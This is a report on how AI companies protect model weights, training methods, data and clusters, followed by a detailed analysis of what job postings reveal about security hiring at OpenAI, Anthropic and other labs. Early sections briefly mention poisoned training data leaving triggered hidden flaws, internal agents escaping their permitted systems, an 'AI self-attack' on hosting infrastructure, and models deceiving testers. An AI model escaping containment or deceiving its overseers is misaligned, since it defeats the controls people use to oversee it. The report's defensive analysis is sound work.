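# Security practices and investment at AI companies

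## What AI companies protect, and what a security team does

Security at an AI company means protecting its systems, models, data and premises. It includes containment, which means keeping the company's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) within the systems and permissions meant for them. Companies publish little about how good their security is, partly because a detailed account would help attackers. Outsiders have to rely on job advertisements, estimates of staff numbers, company statements, legal filings, a few outside assessments and breaches that become public.

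### The assets

Model weights get the most attention. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit research organisation RAND, compares the cost of making a model with the cost of using a stolen one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, so a thief avoids almost all of the expense. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can watch for a transfer that large.

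Training methods and code have no such advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel, points out that a method can be found in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who use it. Some of the most valuable methods are tiny, and experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

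AI companies also protect customer data (what people type and upload) and computing clusters, the banks of linked AI chips on which everything runs. OpenAI's job description for a *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers clusters, weights and user data. Internal agents are a newer concern. To be useful, they need credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that open code repositories and clusters, so anyone who takes over an agent gets access to whatever it can reach. Restricted material can also be exposed without an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show such material to an employee who isn't authorised to see it.

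### The threats

Theft by outsiders is the threat RAND has studied most. Its 2024 report lists 38 ways to get at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-in and military takeover. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. By the time of the report, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

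Insiders already have access that an outsider would have to gain. An employee may take a bribe, give in to extortion, or have applied for the job on someone else's behalf. Many leaks involve no bad intent. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human routes above all others, a category that included both spies and people who talk too freely at conferences and parties.

Sabotage of training differs from theft because the attacker changes something instead of copying it. Poisoned training data, for instance, can leave a model with a hidden flaw that a certain input triggers. An attacker might also use sabotage to steal, by poisoning a model so that it reveals secrets when triggered. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. They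 gave their highest score for importance to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

The remaining threat is a company's own agents leaving the systems they are permitted to use. An agent is already inside the network and holds credentials, so it doesn't face most of the obstacles that slow an outsider. Gekker and colleagues call the extreme case an AI self-attack, in which an advanced system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. Their experts ranked modelling this threat fifth among the most cost-effective work.

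### RAND's five security levels

The usual measure of protection is RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5. A system at each level can probably stop a given class of attacker, and RAND gives a rough headcount, duration and budget for a single operation by each class. RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The levels are cumulative, so the last column gives only examples of what each one adds.

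| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Size of one operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; mandatory outside reviews |
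| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
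| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use; eight independent layers |

A company at SL2 is still vulnerable to its own staff. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at that level, though it calls them one of the biggest risks there. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first set of requirements for data centres at that level, but it does not show whether anyone meets them.

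The experts agreed fairly well on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore has much less expert agreement behind it than a claim to have reached SL2.

RAND's scale covers the theft of weights, but not tampering, outages or misuse through a company's ordinary paid interface. Readers can infer little directly from a high level about sabotage or containment, though some of the same controls help with both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel scale for training methods, using the same five attackers, and note that a company might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2. A claim of "SL3" therefore needs to name the asset it covers.

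RAND designed the levels partly for use in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which protections they will apply as their models become more capable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

### The parts of a security function

A company's security function is the staff, teams and budget devoted mainly to this protection. Job descriptions are the best public source on how the work is divided, though they show only what work a company wants done.

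Infrastructure security protects the machines and networks that everything else runs on. OpenAI asks its infrastructure engineers to encrypt checkpoints, among other tasks. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights that engineers save at intervals during training, and an unencrypted one on a forgotten disk is about as useful to a thief as the finished model.

Detection and response teams assume that some attacks will get through. They collect records of activity across the company's systems, sort real alarms from false ones, and cut off intruders. OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead* runs this work and also has to figure out how to detect and respond to trouble from agents operating at scale across the infrastructure. OpenAI asks that the lead hold a Top Secret clearance or be willing and eligible to get one, which gives some idea of the adversaries it has in mind. Anthropic wants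 its detection engineers to lead the response to threats ranging from external attacks to insiders.

Insider-threat work is delicate because it uses many of the same tools on people who have authorized access. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* writes and tunes rules that flag abuse of access or theft of intellectual property, and works with the HR and legal departments to supply evidence for investigations. The rules have to catch theft without flagging so many researchers doing their normal work that investigators can't keep up. Anthropic's comparable role, *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform (Insider Risk)*, builds the software that such investigators use.

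Product security deals with flaws in what the company sells. At OpenAI, the *Security Engineer, Application Security* finds and mitigates vulnerabilities in software applications, and the *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* probes the agent products as an attacker would.

Physical security covers buildings, people and, increasingly, data centres. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* sets standards for door access, video surveillance and intrusion detection at those sites. That job is in OpenAI's Security department, while the *Data Center Physical Security Regional Lead* is in a separate department, Corporate Security. A count of security staff by department name therefore depends on which departments are included.

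Compliance means proving to auditors, customers and regulators that controls exist and operate. OpenAI's *GRC Program Manager, Audit & Controls* (governance, risk and compliance) runs an audit from scoping to closeout and links each control to its owner and to evidence that it works. OpenAI tells applicants to check who owns what and which systems are in scope, rather than assume that last year's answers still hold. The same advice is useful to outsiders reading a compliance certificate.

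### Where security stops

Security is often confused with two related kinds of work, safeguards and alignment. Safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. For example, a safeguards engineer might train a classifier that screens the model's inputs and outputs to block questions about nerve agents. Alignment work tries to make a model behave as its developers intend, and includes research into why a model deceives its testers. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, by contrast, is a security role. The engineer builds sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can run), identity checks and network controls, which limit what an agent can reach however it behaves.

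Security work sometimes overlaps with safeguards and alignment work. The agent security engineer also strengthens OpenAI's safety monitoring, which might equally be the job of safeguards or alignment staff. Job titles can also mislead. OpenAI's *Full Stack Software Engineer, Cybersecurity Products* builds tools that customers use to find flaws in their own software, but a keyword search for "security" would count the post as protection for OpenAI.

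The distinction between these categories matters because a company can be good at one and poor at another. However, the safeguards on a closed model are only as strong as the security of its weights, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model with the classifiers switched off.

### From money to outcomes

Evidence about AI company security covers four things, each of which affects the next: resources, practices, capacity and outcomes. Companies use money and staff to carry out practices, which are the controls and routines actually in use. These practices give a company its security capacity, which is its ability to prevent, detect and recover from attacks by a stated class of attacker. Capacity then affects outcomes, meaning whether thefts, leaks and sabotage occur. Measuring only the one that is easiest to observe is not enough to infer any of the others.

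A company's spending on security is an imperfect guide to its practices. A job posting shows a wish to hire, and the person hired may spend the year answering customers' questionnaires. Gekker and colleagues note that even where a fix exists, its cost, the difficulty of integrating it or a lack of organisational capacity can delay or prevent its adoption. Spending can also understate a company's protections. RAND observes that organisations gain various protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers, so a small firm with no security staff may have better basic controls than one would expect from its payroll.

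A company's security practices do not add up neatly to its capacity to resist attack, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND gives the example of a company with comprehensive defences except for a second, less protected copy of the weights, which the thief takes. More spending on software defences does nothing about a bribed employee. RAND's experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong at each security level than on which measures matter most. If they cannot say which controls matter most, the number of controls a company has is a poor measure of its security.

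Whether a company is breached depends on its security capacity, but also on who attacks, how often, and luck. Suppose, for illustration, that any single attack on a company has a 2% chance of success. If 50 groups each attack once, independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A breach is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and RAND lists Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. A clean record is also weak evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that improves its detection may appear less secure, because it starts finding intrusions it used to miss.

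### The kinds of firm

This evidence reveals more about some firms than others. Stand-alone labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have their own hiring pages and security teams, so they are the easiest to observe. Labs inside listed technology groups, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, can use the parent's security staff and data centres, and outsiders can seldom tell how much of the parent's security effort goes to protecting AI.

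Chinese developers recruit largely through other channels and are subject to different disclosure rules. Some, including DeepSeek, also publish their models' weights, and there is no point in guarding copies of a public model. A smaller effort to protect weights therefore need not mean carelessness. These companies still have training methods, user data, clusters and unreleased models to protect.

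Start-ups that build on others' models usually have no frontier weights. They hold customer data and the credentials for their supplier's model, and they may have nobody whose main job is security.

AI labs also share secrets with their suppliers. Data vendors, which recruit people to write and grade training material, can see what a lab is trying to teach its next model, and evaluators may get access to models before release. RAND counts vendors with access to information among the routes an attacker can use, so a lab's security depends on its suppliers' security too. Suppliers are also a source of evidence about their clients, but they have commercial interests of their own. Irregular, for example, sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming (attacks by arrangement, to find weaknesses) to frontier labs and governments. Three of its staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, where they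 disclose that the paper's calls for more auditing and red-teaming could expand Irregular's market.

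## What job postings show about security hiring

Job postings are the most detailed public evidence about how AI companies staff their security. Companies write them to attract applicants, so the postings describe teams and duties that companies seldom discuss elsewhere. A count of security postings depends on which jobs the counter classes as security, and that choice can more than double the total.

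### How to count security openings

The usual measure of security hiring is the share of a company's open roles on a given day that are in security.

The first step is to collect every open role from the company's own careers page, though even an official list may include entries that are not vacancies. In early March 2026, Anthropic's careers page, *Join our team*, listed more than 330 roles. Four were labeled "Expression of Interest", which usually means a company is collecting names for later.

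Next, the counter removes duplicates. Some are obvious, such as the "Account Executive, Mid Market UKI" and "Account Executive, Mid Market - UKI" that Anthropic advertised on that page, both in Dublin. Others are harder to judge. In August 2026 OpenAI had three entries for a "Security Engineer, Application Security", one in Seattle, one in New York and one covering two locations. These could be three vacancies, or one that OpenAI will fill wherever the best candidate lives. An outsider can't tell, so it is best to give the count both with and without repeats.

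The third step is to assign each role to a function, such as sales, research or security, using the job title, the department the company lists, or the duties in the full description. The duties are the best guide, but they take the longest to read.

When a company is growing fast, security's share of its job openings can fall even as the number of security openings rises. Suppose a company has 20 security openings out of 400, and a year later has 30 out of 750. Its security openings have risen by half, but their share has fallen from 5% to 4%.

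Finally, the counter repeats the count at intervals, using the same rules, to find a trend. Security openings are few enough that one batch can look like a change of strategy. OpenAI's Security department had 37 of the company's 750 openings on 23 August 2026, or 4.9%. Ten more security postings in a week would have raised the share to 6.2%. Reposted jobs can also distort the trend. Anthropic listed a "Red Team Engineer, Safeguards" in March 2026, but the record for Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) gives 10 July as its first publication date. The July posting may be a second vacancy or the old one advertised again, but a counter who relies on publication dates will treat it as new demand either way.

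### Published counts

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, analysed the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Its main finding was that go-to-market roles, meaning sales and the jobs that support it, had grown over the previous year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth came from technical staff who help customers use AI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

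Their published text gives no share for security. The sales figures still matter for calculating one, because changes in sales hiring affect the total number of openings. If sales went from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings, the share for all other jobs fell from 83% to 69%. The security share might therefore have dropped even if Anthropic advertised as many security jobs as the year before, or more.

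A smaller count does have a category with security in its name. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help sort openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its "Safety/Security" category combines AI safety, trust and safety (policing what users do) and security engineering. The text gives no percentage for the category, and one would be hard to compare across companies because, according to the post, OpenAI's openings there were in traditional security, while Anthropic's included machine-learning engineers on its Safeguards team.

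The post also put sales at about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly ten points above what Denain and Hutcheson found. The two counts were made on different dates and may define sales jobs differently. If two careful counts of the same careers pages can differ by ten points on the largest category, a difference of a point or two between companies in security's share of openings doesn't mean much.

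### Anthropic's misuse analysts

In July 2026 Anthropic advertised a batch of jobs that someone could easily miscount as security hires. Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings for people who would stop others from using AI to cause harm, with specialities including explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Axios described AI labs as strengthening their "safety teams", and The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* called the recruitment "safety hiring". The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological and Nuclear Harms* carried the tag "Nuclear security".

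Most of these postings shouldn't be counted as security hiring. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) is the hardest to classify because Anthropic wants applicants who know about exploit development, malware analysis or vulnerability research, as a security team would. But the analyst reviews flagged content and accounts, decides whether the user has broken Anthropic's rules, and reports gaps in those rules to the people who write them. Anthropic lists the job under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)".

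A simple test is whether doing the job perfectly would make the model weights harder to steal. The cyber analyst's job fails this test because the attacker in the job description is a customer and the victim is somebody else's network. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) also fails, since that analyst enforces the company's usage policy. On the day it published the cyber job, Anthropic also advertised for analysts in child safety and in integrity and authenticity, jobs that are clearly not network defence.

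Some titles in the batch are more confusing. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) sounds like a job managing employee logins, but the word "Safeguards" places it with the people who police users. The red-team engineer could be attacking Anthropic's own network, which would be security work, or trying to get past the filters on its models, which would be safeguards work. "Safeguards" in that title points to the filters. Anthropic's *Offensive Security Research Engineer, Safeguards* is for vulnerability researchers, but the risk it describes is that criminals will use language models to automate their attacks. By contrast, Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), published in August, appears to be what its title suggests.

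An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the job titles name the exact harm because that is how the company finds the right candidates. Recruiters write titles for applicants, so there is no reason to expect them to suit statistical analysis.

OpenAI's postings have the same problem. One is for an analyst to track cyber threats, but the description rules out internal investigations and responsibility for protecting infrastructure or responding to incidents. The analyst studies attackers outside the company and briefs the teams that deal with them. Another posting is for a cybersecurity data scientist, who measures how customers find and fix flaws using the products OpenAI sells them. The analyst might count as a security hire at a stretch, but the data scientist shouldn't.

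### The share under narrow and broad definitions

OpenAI's careers page lists a department for every job, so we can see how much the definition of a security job affects the count. The table applies five definitions to the 750 openings listed on 23 August 2026.

| Rule | Openings | Share of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Security department, minus privacy, network and general IT jobs | 28 | 3.7% |
| Whole Security department | 37 | 4.9% |
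| Security and Corporate Security departments | 41 | 5.5% |
| Any title with "security" or "cyber" in it | 48 | 6.4% |
| The two security departments plus Trust & Safety, Safety Systems, Intelligence & Investigations, Model Policy and Preparedness | 71 | 9.5% |

The broadest rule gives a share two and a half times that of the narrowest. Two analysts counting correctly from the same page on the same day could report that security makes up 4% or 9% of OpenAI's openings, depending on which rule they used.

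Since security includes guarding premises, the four Corporate Security jobs belong in the count. They include site security managers in Paris and Mountain View and a travel security manager for Asia. Whether to count the six privacy jobs in the Security department is arguable. Three of them concern "lawful access", which probably means handling official requests for user data. That work is necessary, but it doesn't prevent theft. Excluding the privacy, network and IT jobs but keeping Corporate Security gives 32 openings, or 4.3%. A fair estimate is therefore between 4% and 5.5%. The 9.5% figure covers a good deal of safeguards and alignment work, including research on interpreting models.

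The keyword rule finds 48 jobs and the two security departments list 41, but only 24 jobs are in both groups. The keyword search includes a "Cyber Specialist" in sales, a marketing manager for cybersecurity products, and an account director who sells to national security agencies. It misses the manager of the identity and access platform, two compliance managers and two threat investigators. The totals are close because the errors happen to cancel out, and they might not do so at another company or in another month.

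Department labels are better, though they also miss some security roles. OpenAI lists a "Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware" under Hardware and a "Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader" under Finance.

Merging identical titles makes less difference. It cuts the Security department's openings from 37 to 31, or by about 16%. The other departments lose only about 5% of their openings, even though "Applied AI Engineer" appears five times. Security's share of all openings therefore falls from 4.9% to about 4.4%.

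A broad definition can also create a false trend. Anthropic's careers page listed 14 jobs in its safeguards group in early March 2026 and 20 by late April, before the July batch. These figures aren't evidence that Anthropic increased its security hiring that spring and summer, though it may have. They would appear to show an increase if safeguards jobs were counted as security jobs.

### The 80,000 Hours job board

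A much higher figure for security comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. An analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 used the skill labels that the board attaches to each job. Across all employers, 18.7% of postings were labelled as needing information security skills. At the AI labs (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek), the figure was 48.7%, or 314 of 645 postings, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. Anthropic supplied 253 of the lab postings but didn't skew the result much, since its own figure was 45.5%.

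The 80,000 Hours job board doesn't list all openings at AI labs, so it doesn't show that nearly half of them are in security. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 80,000 Hours explains that it aims to include only roles that can contribute to a career in reducing the largest risks from AI. Security jobs at a lab often meet that standard, while sales jobs hardly ever do.

Selection alone could make security's share of the board's listings much larger than its share of actual openings. Suppose AI labs have 1,000 openings, 50 of them in security, and the board lists all 50 but only one in 18 of the other 950, or about 53. Security then makes up 50 of the 103 jobs on the board, or 49%, although its true share is 5%.

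The numbers fit this pattern reasonably well. In late March 2026, 80,000 Hours' employer page *Anthropic* listed 38 open roles, with a note that it included only safety, policy and security roles. Anthropic's own page had listed more than 330 earlier that month. If 45.5% of the 38 called for information security, that is about 17 jobs, or roughly 5% of Anthropic's openings. This estimate is rough because it applies a three-year average to one month and assumes that the board had found all the security jobs. The board also inflates the share of research jobs, which make up 37% of its lab postings, compared with the 12% and 7% that Denain and Hutcheson found in the full lists.

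The labels also don't correspond exactly to security functions, because they describe the skills a job needs. One posting can have two or three labels. At the labs, 129 postings combined information security with software engineering and 52 combined it with research. A posting for a safeguards analyst who has to understand malware could get an information security label even if the job doesn't involve protecting anything that belongs to the company.

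Trends on the board are also hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, but it says it also got better at finding jobs over the years. It acknowledges that it must have made some mistakes in selecting and labeling roles.

The analysis supports a narrower claim, that security skills are in more demand than research skills among the lab jobs 80,000 Hours considers important for reducing AI risk. That is useful to someone choosing a career, but it doesn't measure how labs divide their hiring.

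### Pay

Pay is one of the more concrete details in a job posting, because many employers include a salary range. OpenAI's *Security Engineer* posting for application security lists $260,000 to $385,000 a year, according to a copy on the job site Simplify.

That range casts some doubt on a higher figure from the data vendor Thinknum. *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* puts the average salary for OpenAI's security openings at $407,500, the second highest of any team, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI is working hard to protect its weights and training data. That average is above the top of the range for the application security job. More senior openings or a change in pay between the two dates could explain the gap, but neither is confirmed. Thinknum doesn't list the security openings behind its average or say how many there were, so nobody can check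 the figure against the postings. Even if it is right, high pay might only mean that security engineers are scarce.

Mislabelled jobs can also distort pay averages. The job site Hotfix lists Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, which pays $320,000 to $425,000, under "Security", although the engineer builds tools to detect abuse by users. If Anthropic's security engineers earn less, an average that includes such jobs would overstate what the company pays for security.

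Press reports of the July analyst jobs were less precise than the postings. Axios reported pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. That fits the radiological and nuclear analyst, at $245,000 to $285,000, but is too low for the cyber analyst, at $285,000 to $330,000. The Next Web repeated Axios's range but also wrote of "mid-six-figure salaries", which most readers would take to mean about half a million dollars. The cyber analyst's pay starts $40,000 higher than the other analyst's. People who can analyse malware probably have more employers to choose from than people who understand radiological weapons, and Anthropic may have to bid against corporate security teams for them.

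### Teams, threats and locations

Individual postings are often more informative than any total, especially about new kinds of work. Two OpenAI openings from August 2026 have "Secure Manufacturing & Stealth" in their titles, one for an investigator and one for a partner to the marketing team. In March, Denain and Hutcheson had found 15 openings for a consumer device that OpenAI hadn't released. Together, these postings suggest that OpenAI is hiring people to keep its hardware plans from leaking. That work has little to do with model weights and would be easy to miss in a discussion only about them.

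Postings can also show how a company divides its security work. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job candidates, describes nine security teams. One of them, Identity and Secrets, manages the credentials that protect model weights, customer data and training data. It is also adapting Anthropic's access systems to agents that work by themselves for hours, since controls designed for human employees don't suit them well. Two others work on operating systems and on firmware, the code built into chips and network switches. The guide is undated, unsigned and hosted on an outside website, so it deserves less weight than Anthropic's own careers page. Its descriptions of the teams' missions also don't show how much of the work is finished.

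Job titles sometimes show which threats worry a company. OpenAI's postings include "Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response" and, in its Preparedness department, "Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats". Titles also give some idea of seniority. OpenAI wants both a principal security engineer and a principal software engineer for infrastructure security, and companies usually reserve "principal" for engineers who set technical direction. However, senior jobs are the most likely to be missing from public lists. 80,000 Hours often hears from employers who want very experienced people but may not advertise for them.

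The locations in job postings are usually reliable, because applicants need to know them. In August OpenAI was looking for detection and response engineers in Europe as well as the United States, which would help it cover nighttime hours in San Francisco. It also wanted a threat investigator in London and a compliance manager for US government work in Washington.

Job postings don't show how many people already work in security. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or might not exist yet. A company with no security openings may have a full team or no team. Openings can also rise because staff are leaving. A company that moves its own engineers into security, or buys a start-up for its staff, may never advertise the jobs.

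A posting also doesn't show how many people the company will hire, since one advertisement can lead to one hire, ten or none. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) first appeared on 22 January 2025 and was still on the company's job board in August 2026. The posting would look the same whether Anthropic had failed to find anyone good enough, which would be a worrying sign about its security, or had hired several people and wanted more, which would be reassuring.

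## Which firms and roles job postings miss

Job postings cover some AI companies much better than others. A stand-alone lab lists its own security jobs, but a lab inside a large corporate group, a Chinese developer or a small start-up may have decent security and hardly any postings. Every kind of firm also hires some people without advertising, and some postings never lead to a hire.

### Coverage by type of firm

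Stand-alone labs are the easiest to observe, and the main gap in their postings is work they buy from other companies. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data work at xAI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated jobs for human labellers. Other labs also need people to label data, but they tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly. A lab can outsource guarding, penetration testing or overnight monitoring in the same way, and that work would not appear on its careers page.

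A lab inside a large group can use the group's staff. DeepMind's job ads reveal little about how it sells its models because, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, Google's existing sales organisation handles distribution for Gemini. Google's staff probably handle much of DeepMind's security too. Counting only DeepMind's own security openings would therefore understate its protection, while counting all of Google's would overstate it, since many of those jobs involve protecting email, advertising and cloud customers.

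Chinese developers advertise mainly in Chinese on domestic recruitment sites such as BOSS Zhipin, so studies built on US postings leave out most of this hiring. If such a dataset has no security postings for DeepSeek, the data is missing and doesn't show whether DeepSeek is hiring security staff.

Small start-ups may have no security job to list, and small firms commonly have no openings at all. In *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013) found that 88% of US workplaces had no vacancies at the end of an average month, based on official data from 2001 to 2006.

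Suppliers' staff can work on a lab's security for years without the lab posting a job. The supplier advertises the position instead, and its advertisement may not name the lab. Official US vacancy statistics don't fill this gap because they exclude positions that a temporary help agency, outside contractor or consultant will fill.

### How the large databases are built

Researchers can read the careers pages of four labs by hand, but to cover thousands of companies they usually buy postings in bulk from a data company such as Lightcast. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes four main steps: collecting advertisements, removing duplicates, matching each advertisement to an employer, and labelling it.

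Lightcast uses programs called spiders to regularly copy job advertisements from company websites and job boards. It has used more than 220,000 sources. The same job often appears on many sites, so Lightcast compares the title, company and location of each new advertisement with those from the previous 60 days and discards duplicates, which make up as much as 80% of what it collects. After 60 days the same job counts as new, so an employer that posted the same advertisement every day for a year on different sites would have six postings in the database.

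These rules are sensible for a national labor market but can undercount the jobs on one company's security team. Lightcast simplifies job titles, for example shortening "Data Science Manager, Messenger" to "Data Science Manager". Many of OpenAI's security jobs have titles like "Security Engineer, Application Security" and "Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response". If Lightcast shortens both to "Security Engineer", its software could count the two jobs as one vacancy when they are in the same city and posted on different sites.

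Counts of active postings can also miss jobs that are advertised for a long time. Lightcast treats an individual advertisement as expired after at most 60 days, and a posting that combines several advertisements as expired after at most 121 days. Under these rules, Anthropic's 19-month-old posting for an application security engineer would have left the count long ago, unless Anthropic republished it.

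Matching postings to employers matters most for labs that belong to larger companies. Lightcast generally files a subsidiary's postings under the parent, so DeepMind's could be counted as Google's. It also files TikTok's under ByteDance, so a count of ByteDance's security jobs would mix jobs protecting a video app with jobs protecting AI models. Some advertisements can't be matched to any employer. An earlier version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* warns that employers in some markets commonly hide their names until a candidate has passed an initial screening. For *Vacancies, Employment Outcomes and Firm Growth* (2021), Bagger, Fontaine and colleagues had to discard 681,633 of 1.9 million Danish online advertisements, or 36%, because they lacked the employer's registration number.

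Lightcast's software labels each posting with an average of 13 skills, using the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Every month, Lightcast applies its newest labels to all its past postings. This makes different years easier to compare, but two researchers who download the same year's data at different times may get different counts.

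Researchers also exclude some postings from their data. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) dropped staffing companies, internships and part-time jobs from Lightcast's data before studying how remote work affected firms' use of generative AI. That filter was reasonable for his question, but a security study that copied it would miss any guards and analysts who work at a lab through an agency.

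Filters based on job titles can be just as drastic. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 2,254 US postings for privacy jobs and kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related search term in the title and privacy duties in the description. Even among those, dozens had titles such as "Compliance Analyst". Security work can also appear under such titles, as it does with OpenAI's compliance managers.

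The definition of an AI job can affect the count of postings more than all the data cleaning. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) found 1.6 million US postings since 2010 for people who build AI systems. Using CSET's older, broader definition of AI jobs, they found 80 million in the same data.

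### CSET's study of AI and cybersecurity jobs

An earlier CSET study, *U.S. Demand for Talent at the Intersection of AI and Cybersecurity* (Martinez and Musser, 2020), is the closest thing to a published database count of AI security jobs, though it is now mostly of historical interest. It examined whether US employers were looking for people with both AI and cybersecurity skills, using job postings from 2010 to 2019 collected by Burning Glass, which later became part of Lightcast.

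Martinez and Musser counted a posting as a cyber job if it mentioned at least one skill from a set of groups such as network security, and as an AI job if it mentioned at least one from groups such as machine learning. About 34,000 postings met both conditions in 2019. They report growth of about 2,700% since 2010, but they also say there were only a few hundred such postings in 2010. The two figures don't quite fit, because that growth would imply a starting point of about 1,200. The overlap was small even in 2019, when only about 5% of cyber postings asked for any AI skill.

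The first search returned many irrelevant postings. Many of these were in healthcare, and Martinez and Musser suspected the cause was US privacy law, which often requires health workers to have information security training. They solved most of the problem by excluding five career areas, including healthcare. A search of an AI lab's postings could similarly return irrelevant jobs if it included every posting that lists following the security policy as a duty.

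Martinez and Musser's list of top employers also illustrates how work can appear under a contractor's name. CACI, a government contractor, had the most postings over the decade, with 3,736, while Deloitte had 2,532 and Booz Allen Hamilton had 1,651. Direct demand from public administration barely changed, but Martinez and Musser concluded that government agencies might still be getting much of this work done through contractors.

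The study provides little evidence about security at today's AI companies. Its data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, and no stand-alone AI lab is among the top 15 employers. It also examined demand for people who could build and use AI tools for cybersecurity, which is a different question. The most common job titles were closer to those of AI jobs than to those of cybersecurity jobs, which suggests many postings were for data scientists who knew some security.

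### How representative the databases are

Vendors and independent researchers give very different estimates of coverage. Lightcast claims that since 2013 its monthly figures have averaged 99.1% of the jobs in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly US government survey of vacancies at about 16,000 workplaces. Michael Dalton, Lisa Kahn and Andreas Mueller reported much lower coverage at the American Economic Association's 2023 conference session *Hiring Difficulties, Recruitment Intensity, and the Dynamics of Vacancy*. They matched Burning Glass postings to individual employers in official data and found that the postings equalled 22% of new openings in 2007 and 49% in 2020.

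The estimates differ partly because they use different counts of vacancies. JOLTS records the vacancies open on the last business day of the month, while Dalton and his co-authors compared postings with all new openings during the month. Davis and colleagues estimate that new vacancies in a month average 3.6% of employment, and those open at month's end 2.7%. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between 99% and 49%. The lower estimate deserves more weight because it comes from matched employers, and because the higher one comes from Lightcast, which sells the data.

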